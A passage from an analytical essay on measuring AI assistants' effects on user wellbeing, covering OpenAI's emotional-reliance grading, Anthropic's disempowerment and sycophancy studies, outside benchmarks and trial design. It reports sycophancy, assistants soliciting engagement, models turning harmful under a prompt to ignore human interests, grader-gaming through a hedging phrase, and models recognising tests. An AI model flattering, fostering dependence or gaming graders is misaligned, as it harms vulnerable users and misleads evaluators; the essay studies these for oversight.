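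This second-hand account doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the goal. The goal is also consistent with OpenAI's statement in August, which named daily return as one of its measures of success. A company can stop measuring success by time spent and still have a commercial reason to make its assistant more agreeable.

### From a principle to a training signal

OpenAI's work on emotional reliance, published the same month, shows how a company turns a principle about people's lives into a training target. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, now states explicitly that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. This principle is narrower than wanting users to have good relationships, because OpenAI controls only the model's replies.

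OpenAI then writes a detailed guide to good and bad replies, which it calls a taxonomy. The one for emotional reliance covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Ana now asks ChatGPT how to roast a chicken, when she used to call her father, and that doesn't fit the description. If assistants make people lonelier mostly by replacing such calls, the guide leaves out most of the problem.

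Next, a grader applies the guide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that language models do the grading and that the main measure is whether a reply avoids forbidden content. A model can therefore get full marks without helping anyone. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who judged replies in these sensitive areas agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and a grader can't match both clinicians when they disagree.

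Finally, OpenAI uses the same guide to train the model to give better replies. Anything missing from the guide is missing from both the training and the test, so the model can score well despite the gap.

A standard applied to individual replies can miss how they affect the user, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. In the improved reply, ChatGPT explains that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others too, then asks why talking to it feels easier. The question could help someone understand why they avoid people, but it also invites them to keep chatting, and the transcript doesn't show whether they saw a friend that week.

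OpenAI reported large improvements. In its automated test for emotional reliance, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version of GPT-5 complied with the guide in 97% of cases, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o. The table converts the automated scores into reductions in undesired replies, to match the form of the clinicians' results.

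| Subject | Fall according to the AI grader | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |

The two columns use different older models for comparison, so the gaps between them don't measure the grader's error. Still, clinicians found the most improvement where the grader measured the least. This could happen if the model had learned to meet the grader's standards more than the clinicians', or if the August model had been worse than GPT-4o on the first two subjects. Having clinicians and the grader score the same replies would help distinguish between these explanations.

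OpenAI estimated that poor replies on emotional reliance fell by about 80% in ordinary use. It found signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, which would be 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

Emotional reliance is now one of OpenAI's standard tests, and newer models have done better on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on a set of deliberately hard voice prompts, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode. Of the new model's eight scores, only the one for mental health was lower. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. But OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its reports because the policies, graders and test questions change, so the 97% from 2025 can't be used as a baseline for 2026.

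According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that the newer model handled simulated mental health crises much better but still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. That weakness seems close to the problem that break reminders are meant to address.

### What did Anthropic find in real conversations?

Anthropic's published work on wellbeing has concentrated on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. For a 2026 study of personal advice, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It then made new training data about giving advice. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and less often on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still an open question what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it.

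In a broader study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether Claude leaves people less in charge of their own lives. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. Having Claude write every message to a new girlfriend, and even choose the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, would count, but letting it correct a formula wouldn't.

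Researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for problems in the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software. An average over all conversations would hide this difference, since about 40% of them concern software.

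Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not come back and tell the chatbot.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts "mild" as a match for "moderate", and the 8% figure depends on the boundary between them. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone asked the same question every night. A related difficulty, raised in a comment quoted in *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, is how to score good advice that gradually weakens a person's habit of deciding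 for themselves, since each conversation might look helpful.

The study also adds to the evidence against relying on users' approval. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Approval was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. People can mark a reply down once they know it has hurt them, but someone who has just adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

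Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer and gives a score used in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The highest-scoring answer was disempowering about as often as one picked at random, so training on that score would probably leave the problem about as common as before.

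Their own grader was unreliable too. It sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A model that Anthropic trained against this grader could learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

### Benchmarks from outside the companies

Outside groups have built benchmarks, which put many models through the same test. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the first results from one of the broadest. ImpactBench covers 809 behaviors, such as recommending professional help or making value judgments for the user. Each behavior has six scenarios, three with a teenage user and three with an adult. One AI model plays the user and puts pressure on the assistant over several turns, and another judges the conversation. Testing ten assistants produced 48,540 conversations.

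The assistants showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of tests but avoided undesirable behavior in only 53.1%. They avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. In one conversation, an assistant first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually supplied the whole essay, a change that a test of single replies would have missed.

The 1.7% may depend heavily on the definition, since a closing question could be an attempt to keep the user talking or ordinary politeness. MIT Media Lab notes that several definitions are still under review. The AI judge matched the majority view of the lab's outside experts in 83.3% of cases, but on some behaviors the experts agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. The lab also warns that the scores are proxies. An assistant can pass a test of supporting people's agency without its users becoming any more independent.

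HumaneBench, from a Silicon Valley group called Building Humane Technology, uses 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. According to Built In, it scores models on eight principles, beginning with respect for users' attention. ForkLog reports that 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up. Those 2025 models have since had successors. The result is most relevant to companion apps, whose makers write the instructions, and less so to someone using ChatGPT as OpenAI supplies it.

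The Flourishing AI Benchmark is closer to an objective list theory of wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scores models on seven dimensions, including relationships, health, finances, meaning and faith. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) reports that the first 28 models scored between the high 40s and the high 80s out of 100, all below the threshold of 90 for supporting flourishing. The test used single questions and answers, so it couldn't detect a habit that develops over weeks.

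Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, also publishes a version with a Christian standard. In June 2026, Gloo found that none of 36 models scored above 78 on it, and the average score for faith was 50. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) also found that scores for Anthropic's models fell significantly more than those for OpenAI's GPT-5 family when the standard changed from general to Christian. The models were the same in both tests, so a buyer who wants the "best" model for flourishing first has to decide whose idea of flourishing to use. Gloo at least states its standard openly, whereas a company's private grader also contains judgments about a good life that users can't inspect.

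### Three hours after eleven

Suppose Ben and Carla each talk to an assistant from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. Ben is fixing a program due at 9 a.m. Carla is asking, for the tenth night this month, whether her husband's short replies mean he is losing interest in her. The assistant helps Ben find the bug. It kindly tells Carla that people send short messages for many reasons, and suggests that she talk to her husband.

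| Measure | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 180 | 180 |
| Rating that night | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-up |
| Return the next night | No | Yes |
| Rubric applied to one conversation | Pass | Pass |
| Rubric applied to the whole month | Pass | Probably fail |
| Survey a week later | Tired the next day, but glad he did it | Felt calm until breakfast, and still hasn't asked her husband |

The two sessions look the same in minutes and ratings, and Carla's looks better on return rate. Both would probably pass a rubric for single conversations, because each reply to Carla is kind, doesn't claim to know what her husband is thinking, and encourages her to talk to him. The problem is visible only across ten nights, so the assistant or the grader needs a record of her earlier conversations to see it, and she may not want anyone to keep one. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy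 worse.

The survey results could also be the reverse. Ben's program might crash on Thursday because he pasted in code he didn't understand. Carla might say the assistant talked her out of sending a furious message at 1 a.m., and that she and her husband had a good conversation on Saturday. A rubric could pass or fail the assistant in both cases without measuring either outcome.

Even the survey doesn't show what would have happened without the assistant. Ben might have missed his deadline, or found the bug himself by midnight. Carla might have woken her husband and asked him, or lain awake. To estimate the assistant's effect, a company has to randomly assign many people like them to different versions and compare the groups.

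### Who decides what is good for Carla?

If the assistant declines to reassure Carla on the eleventh night, it overrides what she wants at that moment. OpenAI describes its approach to personal problems as "guiding—not deciding". When someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its own may disempower them.

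But withholding an opinion also involves a judgment about what is good for someone. A woman who has weighed the question for a year may want a blunt second opinion but gets another list of pros and cons. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgment, such as a doctor's, isn't always harmful. They also think safety should come before autonomy when someone is in acute crisis.

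Scale makes the problem harder because a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* observes. The commentary *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* welcomes OpenAI's later measures. It argues that the company may need blunt rules, because its models do have these problems and acting clumsily is better than not acting, but it would object to many of the details if Anthropic applied them to Claude.

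How forcefully an assistant should intervene depends partly on how often it will be wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. If a detector found 90% of them but also flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A gentle question would do little harm to the people wrongly flagged, but ending their conversations would be hard to justify.

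Adults can dismiss the visible features, such as Claude's quiet hours, which Anthropic calls "reminders of your own preferences", but they may not know when a behavior has been trained. Carla can see a break reminder and close it. If her assistant becomes less reassuring, she can't easily tell whether the cause is something she wrote or a new training signal. A company that trains such a change should at least publish the rule behind it.

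A reasonable policy would let adults change the assistant's warmth, its reminders and how readily it gives opinions, but not switch off the rule against confirming delusions. Someone with a delusion is badly placed to judge whether they need that rule.

Users could also set limits in words, which they can't do with a timer. On a calm afternoon, Carla might tell the assistant to reassure her once a night and then suggest sleep. At 1 a.m. she will probably ask it to forget the instruction, just as Ben overrides his limit at minute 30. The assistant could agree to change the instruction, but only from the next morning, so that she keeps control but can't undo her decision on impulse.

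Companies decide more on behalf of minors than they do for adults. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds on emotional reliance to under-18s and trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or act as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage contact with parents, teachers, counselors or other trusted people. Including people other than parents is sensible, since some teenagers' problems are with a parent. The case for overriding a 14-year-old's wishes is stronger than the case for overriding an adult's, because parents and schools already do so and young people's views of what they want are less settled. But OpenAI applies these rules to anyone it predicts is under 18, so some adults will be restricted by mistake.

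### What would a credible evaluation look like?

A company could start with one change it is willing to withhold from some users, such as training the assistant to notice repeated requests for reassurance. It would give the new version to a random half of users and keep the other half on the old one. Companies already run trials like this before a launch, but to test wellbeing, a company would run the trial for longer and ask users about their lives.

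The surveys should cover loneliness, contact with other people and regret, and should include people who have stopped using the assistant. Otherwise the results won't show when someone is better off after quitting. Surveys about agents should also cover what people feel able to do themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks after their experiment, people who had taken the long break from AI felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each.

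A company can test a change on far fewer people if it surveys only those likely to benefit. Suppose the change makes people with heightened attachment 0.5 SD less lonely and does nothing for anyone else. They are 0.15% of users, so the average improvement across all users is 0.00075 SD. By the formula used earlier, detecting that would take about 28 million people in each group. Among people flagged by the imperfect detector above, about 12% have heightened attachment, so the average improvement is 0.06 SD and about 4,400 people in each group are enough. The company would have to run the detector on both groups before the change, so that the change can't affect who gets flagged.

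Holdout groups are harder to use for an assistant than for a feed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so people in a 12-month holdout would be using a badly outdated model. A company could instead hold back individual training changes for a few months, and use longer holdouts for features outside the model, such as break reminders and usage dashboards. It shouldn't withhold suicide-crisis protections from anyone, but it can test them by comparing replies and checking how quickly people reach help.

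Companies should also publish uptake as a share of all eligible users. Instagram's figure of 90% covered only teenagers who had already set a reminder. For a break reminder, companies should include how many more people stop because of it.

People outside the company need to be able to check the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that transparency declined in 2025. Outside researchers can test an assistant's replies without much help from the company. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes one such test, in which the research group Transluce found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. Transluce plans to release its tools publicly by the end of the year.

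Studying how people really use an assistant requires the cooperation of the company that runs it. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR run their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise gave it no say over the findings. Such studies can detect reliance that a count of minutes misses. The Stanford team found that people handed Claude consequential work in over half of the conversations, a larger share than earlier research had suggested.

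The arrangement falls short of an audit because Anthropic chose the partners and the researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations. Claude sorted the conversations, and a badly worded question could make it misclassify them without anyone noticing. The teams also had no follow-up surveys of users. Surveys would need users' consent, but they would let researchers connect what happens in a conversation with what happens afterwards, as OpenAI and MIT tried to do in the studies they published in 2025.

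Auditors should keep some of their test conversations secret so that the company can't train on them. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether its models can be tricked into giving dangerous help. In one set of these tests, half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. Even when the test conversations are secret, a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment evaluations, and it could also affect tests of wellbeing.

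The company should also commit in advance to what it will do about a bad result. For example, it could publish a rule that it will withdraw a change if users who have it are lonelier after three months by more than a stated amount, even if they rate the change highly and return more often. In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease against encouraging numbers just before a launch, and it went ahead with the launch on the strength of the numbers.
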